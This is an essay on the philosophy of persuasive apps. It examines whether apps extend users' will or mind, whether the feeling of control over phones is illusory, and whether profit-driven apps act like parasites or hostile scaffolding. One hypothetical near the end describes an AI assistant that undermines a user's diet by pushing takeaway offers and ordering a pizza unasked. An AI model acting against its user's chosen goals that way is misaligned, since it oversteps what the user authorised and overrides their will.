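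At one point Wagner mistakenly writes as if meeting any one of Dworkin's three conditions were enough for paternalism. Dworkin's analysis requires all three; otherwise a robbery would be paternalistic, since it interferes with the victim's liberty. Requiring all three also gives a much simpler argument for part of Wagner's conclusion. A user who knowingly agreed to the prompts has consented, so the prompts aren't paternalistic, whatever is true about minds. But an app can impose a foreign will without being paternalistic. An insurer that acts only to save money doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, yet its app could still push the insurer's aims on people.

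The "agential bias" in Wagner's title is the tendency of philosophers to value what people do over what happens to them. Wagner thinks this bias makes prompts from an app look worse than they are. Following the philosopher Soran Reader, Wagner argues that acting and being acted on always go together, as when a cyclist pushes the pedals and feels them push back. This is a fair reply to the view that following a prompt is inherently a failure of agency. It can't show that any particular prompt is harmless, because feeling the pressure of a competition is very different from feeling the resistance of a pedal.

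### Salad or fish and chips

Wagner distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. First-order autonomy is making small decisions for oneself, such as what to have for lunch or whether to go to the gym today. Second-order autonomy is making large ones, such as deciding to eat better. A person can give up some first-order autonomy to gain more second-order autonomy. If the user in the cafeteria has decided to improve their diet, they carry out that decision by following the app's recommendation to have the salad, even though they would rather have something fried. Wagner describes this as "trading patiency in the fine print for agency in the heading", where "patiency" means being acted upon.

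Psychologists have studied the if-then plan, or "implementation intention", a simple technique for turning large decisions into small ones. The user might resolve, "If the cafeteria has a healthy option, I will take it." An app that shows a reminder at noon helps them notice when the condition is met. Heath and Anderson cite a study in which people achieved difficult goals about three times as often when they had made such plans. In this version of the example, the app does little more than a note stuck to a lunch tray would, and its use is hard to object to.

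Wagner says this is "in the spirit of" Harry Frankfurt, whose theory concerns desires about one's own desires. But Wagner's distinction is between small and large decisions. Wanting to eat better is an ordinary long-term desire, and someone could have it without any view about which of their desires should move them. A person might even resolve to diet while wishing, on reflection, that they cared less about their weight. Wagner would count the resolution as an exercise of second-order autonomy, but Frankfurt might say that the person's will is not the one they want.

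It is also not obvious that the larger decision should win. Heath and Anderson mention a study of women who had decided before labour not to have pain relief. Most changed their minds once active labour began, and almost all of these women had returned to their original view within three months of the birth. This resembles the flip in the table above, but Heath and Anderson remark that one might easily side with the women's choice during labour, because only then did they fully appreciate what pain relief was for. A craving for chips is probably less informative than labour pain. Still, a user who finds every recommended lunch miserable has learned something about the plan, and an app that treats all resistance as weakness would not help them act on it.

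The leaves and the message to friends are harder to defend. Wagner says that apps should offer reasons and incentives rather than bare commands, and that people's goals must come from their own motivation. Citing self-determination theory, Wagner contrasts this with "controlled" motivation, such as the wish to avoid punishment or guilt. A user who orders the salad so that their friends won't hear about the chips seems to have controlled motivation. Wagner no longer mentions the friends when returning to the example to explain how an app can enhance autonomy.

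A defender of this view could say that the user joined the competition voluntarily, much as one partner may give the other permission to nag. That would be a good answer if the user had understood what the messages would be like and could turn them off. But then the app would be part of the user's will because of that understanding and control, as well as the original decision to eat better.

### Whether persuasion should aim to end itself

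Wagner tests the idea of volitional aids against three principles for acceptable persuasive technology, which the philosopher Andreas Spahn proposed in 2012:

- Persuasion should rest on prior consent, either actual or the consent people would have given.
- Ideally, persuasion should aim to make itself unnecessary.
- Persuasion should leave users as much autonomy as possible.

Wagner accepts the principle of consent and suggests that users could watch a video about an app's methods and aims before they can start it. Wagner thinks this would guarantee informed consent, which seems optimistic because, by Wagner's own description, the lunch app's calculations are too complex for its user to follow fully. Wagner also quotes researchers who point out that hospital staff can talk patients through a consent form and answer their questions, whereas medical apps often leave users to find the information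 themselves.

Wagner takes leaving users as much autonomy as possible to mean that users must set the large goals. The app can then take over many small choices without violating this requirement.

Wagner rejects the principle that persuasion should aim to end. According to Wagner, Spahn defends it on the grounds that users and persuasive devices have an unequal relationship. A device can't understand how its user feels, and the user can't argue with it. Manipulative persuasion keeps people in need of guidance, while educational persuasion teaches them to manage alone, as when a nutrition app helps someone form habits that last after they delete it. Wagner replies that if the app is part of the user's will, there is no unequal relationship to end. Someone who outsources willpower to an app has no more reason to aim to do without it than Otto has to do without his notebook.

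The comparison with Otto is of limited help because he can't get his memory back, whereas many users of a diet app could learn to choose their own lunches. Nagel and Reiner (2018), in *Skillful Use of Technologies of the Extended Mind*, accept that apps can extend the mind but distinguish those that replace the brain's abilities from those that train them. They cite work suggesting that regular use of satellite navigation weakens people's own sense of direction, while meditation apps are supposed to strengthen the ability to concentrate. Even if both kinds of app are parts of their users' minds, a user might have good reason to prefer an ability that doesn't depend on a device.

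An extended will also does not require permanent dependence. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who learned arithmetic on an abacus and can now do long calculations without one, moving their fingers slightly as they picture the beads. They say the support has been "absorbed". A lunch app user who had absorbed the support in this way would look at the menu and pick the salad without waiting for the message.

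Wagner is right that needing help indefinitely is compatible with autonomy, and an app shouldn't have to teach everyone to do without it. But Wagner also wants to leave large decisions to users, and whether to keep relying on an app is one of them. Spahn's principle could therefore be weakened to require only that an app make it possible for users to learn to do without it if they wish, which is consistent with Wagner's argument.

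### Whether the app has to be part of the mind

Many philosophers who agree that people depend heavily on tools reject step 4 of Wagner's argument. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink explain that the two sides disagree about whether a tool can constitute part of the mind or only causally affect it. On the extended view, Otto's notebook can be part of his mind, as his neurons are. On the embedded view, which they trace to Robert Rupert, the notebook affects a mind that stays inside the body. If the embedded view is right, the lunch app would be an outside influence, and Wagner could not rely on its being part of the user to conclude that it imposes no foreign will.

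*Technology and the Extended Mind* (2023) calls the claim that external objects can constitute part of the mind the most contentious part of the extended mind thesis. The philosopher John Preston objects that calling the notebook a tool explains perfectly well how Otto uses it, and asks whether the notebook has cured Otto's memory loss. The parity principle doesn't settle the matter, since a critic can reverse it and say that if rotating a shape on a screen isn't thinking, perhaps a device that did the same thing in the skull wouldn't be thinking either.

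Some defenders of the extended mind no longer rely on parity, a match between what tools and brains do. This approach would suit the lunch app, because nothing in a normal head checks cafeteria menus against cholesterol readings. But it does not rule out the embedded view, because a tool can complement a mind without being part of it.

Wagner's best reply is to give up step 4. An alarm clock wakes people at a time they chose, often against their wishes at that moment, yet few would say that it imposes a foreign will on them. That judgment does not depend on whether the clock is part of the sleeper's mind. In *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, Anderson (2013) uses the term "executive autonomy" for the ability to carry out self-chosen intentions, which outside supports such as the clock can strengthen. If the lunch app does the same, it can increase its user's autonomy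 while remaining entirely outside the user's mind. Wagner seems to leave room for this reply, conceding that both the extended mind and the extended will are "hotly debated".

This retreat means that Wagner can no longer reject Spahn's principle on the ground that the user and the app are one system. Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person would also lose its support in this case. Deleting the lunch app without permission would still be wrong, but it would be more like stealing someone's diary than damaging their memory.

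### Trusting without checking

Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts what he reads there without question. Record and Miller argue in *Taking iPhone Seriously* that this is a poor criterion, using the example of drivers who navigate by phone. Skilled drivers look over the route before leaving and compare the instructions with the road signs. When they turn off for petrol, they ignore the voice telling them to go back. Less careful drivers have followed their phones onto railway tracks and into the sea. If automatic trust were the criterion, a phone would be part of a careless driver's mind but not a skilled driver's.

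Clark accepts that if Otto began double-checking his notebook, it would no longer clearly be part of his mind, but he thinks this rarely happens. Record and Miller reply that people check their devices all the time, and have more reason to do so when more is at stake. They also find the concession odd, because a memory that someone doubts is still that person's memory. Clark later suggested that the brain can keep track of how reliable its sources are without conscious effort. Record and Miller think this is often not enough, since a responsible driver who senses that a route is wrong may have to stop and work out why.

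The lunch app makes the difficulty worse for Wagner. A user who accepts every recommendation satisfies the trust criterion, and stops satisfying it if they start asking whether the recommendations still make sense after a change of medication. Yet the questioning user seems more autonomous, and Wagner wants apps to treat people as capable of responding to reasons.

Otto also wrote the entries in his notebook, whereas the user of the lunch app has at most approved of the app in general, not of "salad on Tuesday". Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, distinguish trust in a persuasive technology from trust in the people who design and run it. Otto needs to trust only himself, but the app's user also has to trust the strangers who design and run the app.

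If past endorsement were not required, the app would qualify as part of the user, but so would much else. Rupert imagines a version of Otto who can always reach a directory-enquiries operator and believes whatever number the operator gives. Without the requirement, this Otto would count as already knowing everyone's phone number, which is hard to accept.

Defenders of the extended mind could respond by dropping the requirement of automatic trust, and Record and Miller mention two ways to do this. Defenders could say that a notebook Otto doubts is still part of his mind, just as a doubted memory would be. Or they could apply the trust requirement to the device and the user's checks together, so that a driver trusts the phone as confirmed by the road signs. Record and Miller consider the second option a drastic revision, but say they wouldn't object to it.

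A user can plausibly doubt an app that is part of their will, since people question their own resolutions without ceasing to have them. But then something other than trust has to explain why the app belongs to the user when an advertisement for salad does not. A better test is whether the app continues to depend on the user's intentions, so that its recommendations change if the user changes the goal and stop if the user gives it up. This tests actual control, and even a user who is suspicious of the app can apply it. However, a hired dietitian might also pass, and nobody would call the dietitian part of the user. The test therefore seems to identify things that serve a person's will, whether or not they belong to it, which is all that Wagner's conclusion about foreign wills requires.

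### Goals that the app has shaped

The control test assumes that the goal is the user's. Suppose the person in the cafeteria installed the app to lower their cholesterol. A year later, they care mostly about winning the leaf competition. They endorse this new goal, and every prompt now serves it. The app would drop the goal if they asked, but they no longer want it to.

Frankfurt's theory requires only that desires fit together, so it can't identify a problem here. Wagner also requires the motivation to come from the user, but doesn't explain how to tell whether it still does once the app has influenced it. *Algorithmic seduction* argues that consent alone can't secure autonomy, because AI-based persuasion can weaken people's ability to resist or revise their decisions. The original choice may not have been very careful either. Nagel and Reiner say, without giving figures, that the vast majority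 of people don't consider what an app might do to their minds when they install it.

A defender of Wagner could answer that outside influences shape everyone's goals, with or without a phone. If such influence were enough to make a goal foreign, nobody would have any goals of their own. The user may have started worrying about cholesterol because a doctor frightened them, but no one would say that the goal was the doctor's. People also discover new aims by pursuing old ones. Someone who starts recording meals to lose weight may find that they love cooking.

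The important question, then, is how the app changed the goal. One test is whether the user would still endorse the goal if they saw clearly how they came to have it. The keen cook would probably be delighted. The leaf collector might be amused and go back to worrying about cholesterol, or might be dismayed at having spent a year on leaves. The test isn't conclusive, because an app could in principle influence this reflection too. But a lunch app shapes only a small part of what most people care about, and they can use the rest to judge the app.

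This reply defends Wagner's view best when the user has just installed the app, because their reason for installing it came before they used it and so can't have been caused by it. After months of use, the original choice is weaker evidence that the goal is the user's own. The user could stop using the app for a few weeks to find out whether they still want what it has been helping them get.

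## The view that the feeling of control is often an illusion

Giving up an app for a few weeks may show users whether its goals are still their own, but people who feel in control have little reason to try it. In *The Illusion of Agency in Human–Computer Interaction* (2022), the philosopher Michael Madary argues that the feeling of control is often false. He says people sometimes feel they are directing their taps and swipes when they are only reacting to the screen in fairly predictable ways.

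### Feeling agency without intending the act

Madary begins with cases in which people seem to feel agency over things they did not intend to do. Some patients with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever they see, even after a doctor has told them not to. When an examiner offered one patient three pairs of glasses in turn, the patient put them on one over another. Other patients play whatever role their surroundings suggest, a condition the neurologist François Lhermitte called "environmental dependency syndrome" in 1986. At a buffet, one patient immediately started behaving as a guest and another as the hostess. These patients say they thought they were supposed to act that way, and they don't complain that something is controlling them.

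Healthy people make milder mistakes, which the psychologist James Reason collected from diaries. One person meant to take off only their shoes but took off their socks as well. Another kept opening the old fridge after moving the food to a new one. Madary also cites the "I Spy" experiment, in which people said they had intended stops that an accomplice had made.

People clearly can fail to notice when an action departs from their intentions. It is less certain that they felt agency at the time. Madary infers that Reason's diarists did, because none of them reported feeling controlled from outside, but they may have felt nothing in particular. The patients gave their explanations after the act, so these are judgements of agency, which can differ from the feeling of agency.

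### Supervised and unsupervised action

Madary explains both the slips and the patients with a model that Donald Norman and Tim Shallice published in 1986. It works roughly like this:

1. People have stored routines for familiar actions, called schemas. Seeing a teacup activates the routine for grasping it, even in someone who doesn't want tea.
2. Several routines can be active at once, and the most active one tends to take over the hands.
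3. Conscious attention can raise or lower the activation of each routine, which lets a person hold back an action that conflicts with their goals.

Suppose someone is writing a report with a phone beside the laptop. Seeing the phone activates the routine for picking it up to a level of 6, while typing stands at 5 (the numbers are invented). If the writer is concentrating, attention might raise typing to 8 and lower picking up the phone to 3, so the writer keeps typing. If the writer is worrying about tomorrow's meeting, attention changes neither number, so the writer picks up the phone. A slip happens in the same way. Brain damage has weakened supervision in the patients, so they act on almost anything that activates a routine.

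Madary concludes that people lack genuine agency when they use a phone without a particular intention that could hold back their automatic responses. The model doesn't require such a strong conclusion. Madary's examples of more or less automatic action include dusting a house and walking along a pavement, which people usually do on purpose. Someone who dusts while thinking about something else will still stop if a vase wobbles. Control depends on whether supervision would start when there was a reason for it, so supervision doesn't have to be active at every moment.

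### Interfaces that produce the feeling

Madary then argues that companies tell designers to supply both cues from the laboratory, predictable results and ease of choosing (fluency). Apple's guidelines, which Madary consulted in 2020, advised designers to make controls "familiar and predictable" so that people would feel in charge of the app. Microsoft recommended controls that behave as users expect, to create an "effortless experience". Madary doesn't accuse either company of trying to deceive anyone, since a predictable app is also more pleasant to use. But Madary cites a suggestion by Valérian Chambon, Patrick Haggard and a colleague that people feel agency by default and lose that feeling only when there is enough evidence against their agency. If so, an app can preserve the feeling just by avoiding surprises.

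Apple's advice looks different in context. According to the copy in Principles.design's *iOS 11 design principles*, the same paragraph begins by stating that "people—not apps—are in control" and warns that it is usually a mistake for an app to take over decisions. Apple was therefore recommending predictable controls alongside leaving decisions to users. More recent guidance has a similar mixture. "Effortless" comes first in Microsoft's *Windows 11 design principles*, and Microsoft also tells designers that fluid interactions "extend habits" and that they should keep customers in control. In a 2026 design talk, Apple told developers that letting people recover from mistakes "supports agency". An undo button does more than make people feel in control, because it lets them change what happens. (Guidelines are only evidence of what companies ask for, of course, and many apps ignore them.)

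PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists only one later work that cites Madary's article. That work, Tollon's *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* (2024), accepts that predictable systems will make users feel in control even when they aren't. It adds that users might experience a fluent system as an extension of themselves.

Neither paper shows that the feeling is false in ordinary use. Predictability and ease usually help people control things. A car with smooth, predictable steering gives its driver both the feeling of control and actual control, and the fact that engineers aimed for both is no reason to suspect an illusion. Chambon and colleagues suggest that people rely on ease of choosing because it is a good predictor of actual control. The guidelines show that apps could sustain a false feeling of agency if their users lacked control, but Madary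 needs other evidence that users do lack it.

### What the cameras recorded

Some of that evidence comes from questionnaires about heavy phone use, in which people often say they pick up the phone to escape boredom or loneliness, or because they fear missing out. Madary doesn't count these as particular goals, because almost anything on the phone might serve them. But relieving boredom is a goal, and people can usually tell whether they are still bored. Many of the questionnaires also concern problematic use, so they provide little evidence about everyone else.

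Madary relies more on the camera study by Heitmayer and Lahlou. The researchers asked participants, most of whom lived in London, to film on at least three consecutive days, but only when they felt comfortable. This produced over 200 hours of video. In the interviews, participants could reject the researchers' interpretations. The researchers then noted how long each use of the phone lasted, where it happened, whether the participant was alone and whether a notification had come first.

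On average, participants used their phones for about one minute in every five. One participant compared picking up the phone to covering one's mouth when coughing. Another was very hungry and cooked for about an hour, but then spent fifteen minutes on the phone while the food went cold, and could not understand why. Almost all participants "fidgeted", unlocking the phone or opening and closing apps for no reason they could give. About one interaction in six was a glance at the lock screen, which lasted five seconds on average. Notifications prompted only 16% of these glances.

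This is good evidence that people often pick up their phones without deciding to, but weaker evidence about what happens next. Madary reports that participants who had a specific intention disregarded or forgot it most of the time. Heitmayer and Lahlou describe this happening, as with the forgotten weather forecast, but don't count how often it did. Of the 774 sessions they analysed, 78% consisted of a single activity, and half of all activities lasted 23 seconds or less. A single activity can be a long scroll through one feed, but most were too short for that. The long, aimless sessions that best fit Madary's argument did occur, but they were not typical of this sample.

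The timings also hint at some supervision. Phone uses were about 36 seconds shorter when participants were at work, and about 22 seconds longer when they were alone than when they had company. But the time between uses did not reliably depend on where they were. People may reach for the phone out of habit wherever they are and put it away sooner when they have a reason to, or other people may interrupt them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the durations were so uneven that Heitmayer and Lahlou recommend checking the results in a larger sample.

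Heitmayer and Lahlou also disagree with Madary about the cause. Madary describes actions that the device largely drives, whereas they blame users' learned habits. A later study by Heitmayer, *When the phone's away, people use their computer to play*, partly supports the habit explanation. It found that people at work used their phones less when the phones were further away, but were no less distracted overall. Keeping the phone out of reach evidently didn't remove the urge to do something else, though a computer offers many of the same temptations.

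The more serious gap is that Heitmayer and Lahlou did not measure how much control people felt while using their phones. An illusion of control requires feeling in control while lacking it. Participants' later comments often suggest that they didn't feel in control. Several were fatalistic about their phones, and one said that self-control was difficult without planning in advance. People who say this may be right about how little control they have. Felt control isn't always high during scrolling either, since Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found that TikTok users felt more in control when they had to start each video themselves.

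To detect the illusion Madary describes, researchers would need to interrupt people during a session, ask what they meant to be doing and how much control they felt, and see whether they could stop when given a reason.

### A proposed syndrome

Madary, a philosopher, suggests that long, unsupervised phone use might be a form of "Digital Environmental Dependency Syndrome" (DEDS), named after the condition of Lhermitte's patients. DEDS is not a recognised diagnosis. Madary presents it as a possibility for research and leaves open whether the idea is useful, whether DEDS would be a lasting condition in some people or a passing state in many, and what might put someone at risk.

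The comparison is helpful in one respect, because a phone on the table can prompt someone to pick it up much as a pair of glasses prompts the patient to put them on, and both people may have an explanation ready for what they did. Madary also cites a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues in which people had to hold back a button press when they saw certain signals. The brain activity of excessive smartphone users suggested that they were worse at the early stage of holding back. That result doesn't show that phones caused the weakness, since people who already find it hard to hold back may use their phones more.

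In other respects phone users differ greatly from the patients. According to Madary, the patients can't form intentions that depart from what their surroundings suggest. Every participant in the camera study had ways of avoiding the phone. They hid it under a pillow, left it at home or silenced particular chats, and some gave a friend the passwords to their social media accounts. Tollon draws on the philosopher Mark Alfano's idea that people help to produce the situations that influence them, as these participants did. Their precautions suggest that they expected to have little control once the phone was within reach, but a patient with environmental dependency syndrome could hardly have planned such precautions.

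### What the feeling is about

The experiments on predictability and fluency concern brief events, such as a key press and the patch of colour that follows, whereas app sessions can last many minutes. Madary acknowledges in a note that the two kinds of evidence cover different timescales, and that people may explain their own behaviour partly by fitting it into a longer story about themselves.

The difference in length also involves a difference in what people control. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) separates three things a person can feel they control: the decision, the movement and the outcome. Kong finds that researchers have mostly studied outcomes and, to a lesser extent, movements, and have rarely tried to measure the experience of making a decision. Kong is mainly worried about generative AI, which can influence people while they are still deciding, but the distinction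 applies equally to an ordinary feed.

When people swipe and feel that they moved the page, they are right, so any illusion of control must concern the decision to open the app or keep scrolling. The laboratory evidence Madary relies on doesn't show that a responsive page makes people feel they have decided to stay on it.

One could repair Madary's argument by adding that people treat one kind of control as evidence of another. Because every swipe works, they never ask whether they meant to swipe for half an hour. This is plausible and would explain why someone can feel fine during a session and regret it afterwards. But failing to ask this question is different from having a false feeling of control.

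### Scrolling on purpose

People also scroll aimlessly because they want to. Some of Heitmayer and Lahlou's participants left the phone face up when they hoped for a distraction, or used it to wind down after work. Madary accepts that users often intend to scroll "mindlessly" for recreation. If someone decides to rest by looking at whatever comes up, and would stop if it became upsetting, their feeling of control seems accurate even though they have no goal for any particular swipe.

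Bruineberg and Fabry (2022), in *Extended mind-wandering*, compare this kind of phone use to daydreaming. Researchers estimate that people's minds wander for between a quarter and a half of their waking thought, sometimes deliberately. Bruineberg and Fabry argue that scrolling can likewise be intentional or unintentional, and that people may or may not be aware that they are doing it. They illustrate this with people queueing for coffee:

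- Peter decides to scroll and knows that he is scrolling.
- Karen took out her phone absent-mindedly and suddenly catches herself scrolling.
- Sam also took out her phone absent-mindedly and hasn't noticed that she is scrolling.
- Adam decided to scroll but has stopped noticing that he is still doing it.

Peter is under no illusion of control. Karen may have been, but she has just realized it. Sam fits Madary's description best, though it is unclear how much control she feels over something she hasn't noticed. Adam is harder to classify because he made a real decision and then lost track of it. If he wanted five minutes of distraction and has now missed his turn in the queue, his original decision no longer explains what he is doing. Bruineberg and Fabry say researchers have yet to find out how common each case is, so this work doesn't establish whether the feeling of control is often an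 illusion.

Acting out of habit doesn't always mean losing control. One participant in the camera study routinely opened WhatsApp and email first, calling them "the important things", before moving on to "faffing". The routine was automatic, but its order reflected the participant's priorities. Tollon points out that Aristotle thought people perfected their virtues through habit. Someone who always answers a lonely parent's messages straight away is acting on something they care about, even if they do it without thinking.

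However, a habit isn't a person's own in the relevant sense just because they have it. Marin (2025) considers the argument that any change in someone's habits is legitimate because people become whatever they change into, and responds by asking whether the environment that encouraged the change is hostile or helps people flourish. A simpler test is whether people approve of the habit when they see it clearly. Nearly all of Heitmayer and Lahlou's participants thought they spent too much time on their phones, so the defence probably covers some of their habits but not the total time they spent on them.

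### Hidden manipulation and lost self-knowledge

Madary gives two reasons to worry about illusions of agency. The first is that they hide manipulation. Madary draws on Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which argues that powerful technology companies aim to predict people's behaviour on a large scale by manipulating it. People can resist manipulation only if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice it when they feel completely in control. Madary's examples of what people might be manipulated into doing range from buying a sandwich to taking up arms.

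Part of this worry remains even if users are right that they control every swipe, because they may still be wrong about why a particular post came next. *Jelle Bruineberg and Regina Fabry's reply to commentaries on extended mind-wandering* takes up the term "railroading" from game design. A designer railroads players by letting them feel that they are exploring freely while allowing them to go only where the plot requires. A feed can similarly feel like free wandering to someone who knows little about how the company has selected what they see.

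Such influence may not always be manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic selection nobody can identify one. This poses a problem for Madary's argument, which says that designers need not intend an illusion but then relies on Zuboff's claim that companies manipulate people deliberately. Madary could instead say that people have reason to object to strong influences they can't detect, even if nobody intended them.

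The second reason is that illusions of agency prevent people from understanding themselves. Madary considers this a loss of dignity as well as a practical problem, because someone who knows they are being used as a puppet can at least resent it. This worry has better evidence than the first, and it doesn't depend on showing that anyone felt a false sense of control. Most of Heitmayer and Lahlou's participants were wrong about their own phone use, and a few hours of video were enough to correct them. One participant said watching the recordings had helped because it made them question how much they used the phone.

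## The view that an app serving its maker cannot be part of its user

Heitmayer and Lahlou's participants learned how much they used their phones by watching their own recordings, but the recordings could not show them who was benefiting. The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks think people should ask who benefits before they call a phone part of anyone's mind. In a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, they argue that some phone use is more like living with a parasite.

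### From partner to parasite

In biology, a parasite is a species that lives closely with another, its host, and benefits from this while harming the host. Brown and Brooks use the head louse as an example in *The six-legged smart phone*, a short version of their argument for general readers published in Open Forum. Head lice eat only human blood and soon die if they fall off and don't find another scalp. They make people itch and give them no benefit. In a mutualism, both species benefit. Gut bacteria, for example, feed on what an animal has eaten and improve its digestion and immunity.

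Mutualisms can become parasitic. On the Great Barrier Reef, cleaner wrasse eat dead skin and parasites off larger fish, but they sometimes cheat by nipping the fish they are cleaning. The larger fish may then chase the wrasse away or stop visiting. Biologists call this policing.

Brown and Brooks think that phones have gone the same way. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Phones began as a mutualism, because they helped people to stay in touch, find their way and look things up. Philosophers who called phones extensions of the mind were describing this relationship.
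2. Some of the most popular apps now serve the companies that make them, and those companies' advertisers, more faithfully than they serve users.
3. Users pay for this with lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders.
4. At least some of the time, then, users and their phones are like hosts and parasites, and a parasite is not part of its host.

Policing is difficult here because companies don't advertise the features that keep people scrolling, and users who notice them can't easily give up a phone they need for banking or government services. Brown and Brooks therefore favour collective measures, including legal limits, over individual willpower.

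The claim is more modest than the comparison with lice suggests. In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), a statement from Brown's university, Brown first refers to "our phones" and then narrows this to "some of the apps that we use on them". In ANU Reporter's *is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown also praises what phones have done for people with disabilities or diabetes. Downes (2025) quotes the journal paper as calling phones "symbiotic partners" whose activity reflects companies' goals "at least in part".

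Step 3 needs more support, since the short version lists the harms without figures, and it is unclear what to compare them with. Suppose a map app would be worth 10 to its user without distracting alerts, and the alerts reduce that value by 4 (the numbers are invented). The user is 6 better off than with no app, but 4 worse off than with the same app and no alerts. A fish that gets a thorough clean and one nip is in the same position. Brown and Brooks hope to restore a "net-beneficial relationship", so they seem to think some users would be better off with no app. The complaints about overuse in the camera study are evidence of some harm but not of a net loss. Still, users can reasonably object to the alerts even if the app leaves them better off overall.

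### Hostile scaffolding

A phone has no interests, so the company must be the one that benefits. Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* describes this kind of arrangement without relying on the idea of a parasite. The paper uses "cognitive scaffolding" to mean "external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task". A jacket on the bathroom door handle, for example, makes it easier to remember to dress smartly. Scaffolding is benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's.

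A tool can be bad for its user without being hostile. Someone might spend so long arranging a scheduling app that a competitor gets ahead of them. The app is hostile scaffolding only if the competitor had something to do with it, perhaps by recommending it in the hope that this would happen. The same app can also be benign for one task and hostile for another. For example, a social media app may work very well for finding an old friend but badly affect a user's decisions about when to go to bed.

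Timms and Spurrett take their main examples from casinos. On early slot machines, players could watch the reels and get a fair idea of the odds. On later ones, a random number generator picks the result and the machine then moves the reels to match. Suppose each of three reels has ten visible stops, one of which shows the jackpot symbol. The chance of three jackpot symbols looks like 1 in $10^3$, or 1 in 1,000. But if the generator picks from 50 hidden stops for each reel, and only one corresponds to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in $50^3$, or 1 in 125,000. Many of the other hidden stops correspond to the blanks next to the jackpot symbol, so players also see many near misses. According to the 1984 patent for this design, the machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has.

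Some slot machines had a button for stopping the reels. The button did not affect the result, but players seemed to feel that it did, and they played significantly longer. This is a clearer case of a profitable illusion of control than anything in Madary's evidence about phones.

Casinos also adjust to individual players. One company's system estimated how much each customer could lose before giving up and sent a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos now use less obtrusive methods, such as sending free credits straight to the machine.

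The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that this sort of manipulation is common outside one-to-one dealings. Someone who altered a subway map, for example, could hardly predict whom it would mislead, let alone profit from it. Timms and Spurrett reply that casinos and social media companies control the whole environment and can watch what each person does in it. Many apps earn advertising revenue that grows with the time people spend on them, so a company's interests can conflict with a user's whenever the user might stop using the app. This answers Sterelny's doubt about whether hostile scaffolding could be profitable, but the detailed evidence is about gambling, and Timms and Spurrett say that researchers have yet to estimate how much hostile scaffolding there is.

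### Whether a hostile app could still be part of the mind

Some scaffolding does much of a person's cognitive work outside the head. With a month planner, for example, a person can find two free days in a row by glancing at a grid. Timms and Spurrett call this deep scaffolding and treat it as a form of extended thinking, although they take no position on where minds end. They argue that deep scaffolding can be hostile too. If they are right, an app could do some of a person's thinking while exploiting that person.

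Parts of a person's brain often work against them. They produce cravings the person would rather not have, and they let attention drift during meetings, the kind of wandering that Bruineberg and Fabry compare to absent-minded phone use. We still count these parts of the brain as parts of the person. This is a problem for step 4 of Brown and Brooks's argument, which assumes that something can't be part of a person while working against them.

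Brown and Brooks could answer that an app makes money for someone, whereas a craving doesn't. But a part of an organism can also benefit at the expense of the whole. Timms and Spurrett mention Medea, a gene in flour beetles. A mother with one copy exposes all her young to a toxin, and only the half that inherit the gene can make the antidote. The other half die and the gene spreads, yet it is as much a part of the mother as any of her other genes.

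Beliefs can also serve outsiders. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd Street while Otto sleeps. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, he wakes up with a false belief that the intruder chose for him. The belief is still Otto's, just as a voter persuaded by a propagandist's lie really believes it.

One could therefore accept nearly everything Brown and Brooks say about companies and still conclude that an app can be part of its user's mind. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* suggests that outside control of phones is a much bigger ethical issue if they are part of the mind, and raises the question of what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind. The comparison with parasites can't settle which conclusion is right.

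This view is stronger as an argument about the will. Whether or not an app is part of a person's mind, it isn't carrying out that person's will if it keeps steering them towards the company's goals after they have chosen others. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In another example from Clowes and colleagues, someone goes on a diet, but an AI assistant that has learned their old habits keeps showing them takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. Perhaps nobody planned this, and the assistant may adjust in time.

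Clowes and colleagues are more hopeful about fitness trackers. People use them to set goals, check their progress and change what they do, and the philosopher Michael Bratman regards such planning, reflection and self-regulation as central to human agency. A tracker could therefore be part of how someone governs their own life. But although trackers are easy to use, their workings are hard to inspect, so a user may not know what the maker is trying to achieve or be able to anticipate how the tracker will change them.

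### When influence is illegitimate

Clowes and colleagues think it would be too strict to forbid anyone to alter a tool that is part of someone's mind without first asking that person. Suppose a person relies on an app for facts about women's basketball, and the manufacturer finds a bug that makes some answers wrong. Fixing the bug changes what the user believes, but the user would hardly object, and leaving the bug might be worse. To ask permission, the manufacturer would also need to know who its users are, which would reduce their privacy.

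The fix seems harmless because it serves the purpose for which the person uses the app. This suggests a criterion based on interests, like the one in *Becoming oneself online* (Marin, 2025). Influence is illegitimate if it undermines the user's interests, or if it is indifferent to them while the influencer pursues their own agenda. A company can fail this test without wishing anyone harm. If its feed selects whatever keeps people watching, the company earns the same amount whether they are happy or miserable while they watch.

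Marin credits the criterion to the philosopher Michael Klenk, but Klenk defines manipulation differently in *(Online) Manipulation*. There, people manipulate someone when they try to get that person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk suspects this is often permissible, as when parents use whatever works on a small child. A badge that gets someone to take a walk they will be glad they took might count as manipulation for Klenk yet pass the test of interests.

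The indifference criterion can rule out influences that seem acceptable. A baker who lets the smell of bread drift into the street probably isn't thinking about anyone's diet, and Marin lists advertising in public spaces among the socially acceptable influences. The baker could be excluded by applying the criterion only to steering that people haven't noticed or agreed to, which is how Marin introduces the problem. The criterion also misses some influences that people might object to. Marin points out that living in a digital environment can change people slowly, through many small effects that nobody clearly intended or profited from, and in such cases there is no influencer whose agenda one could examine.

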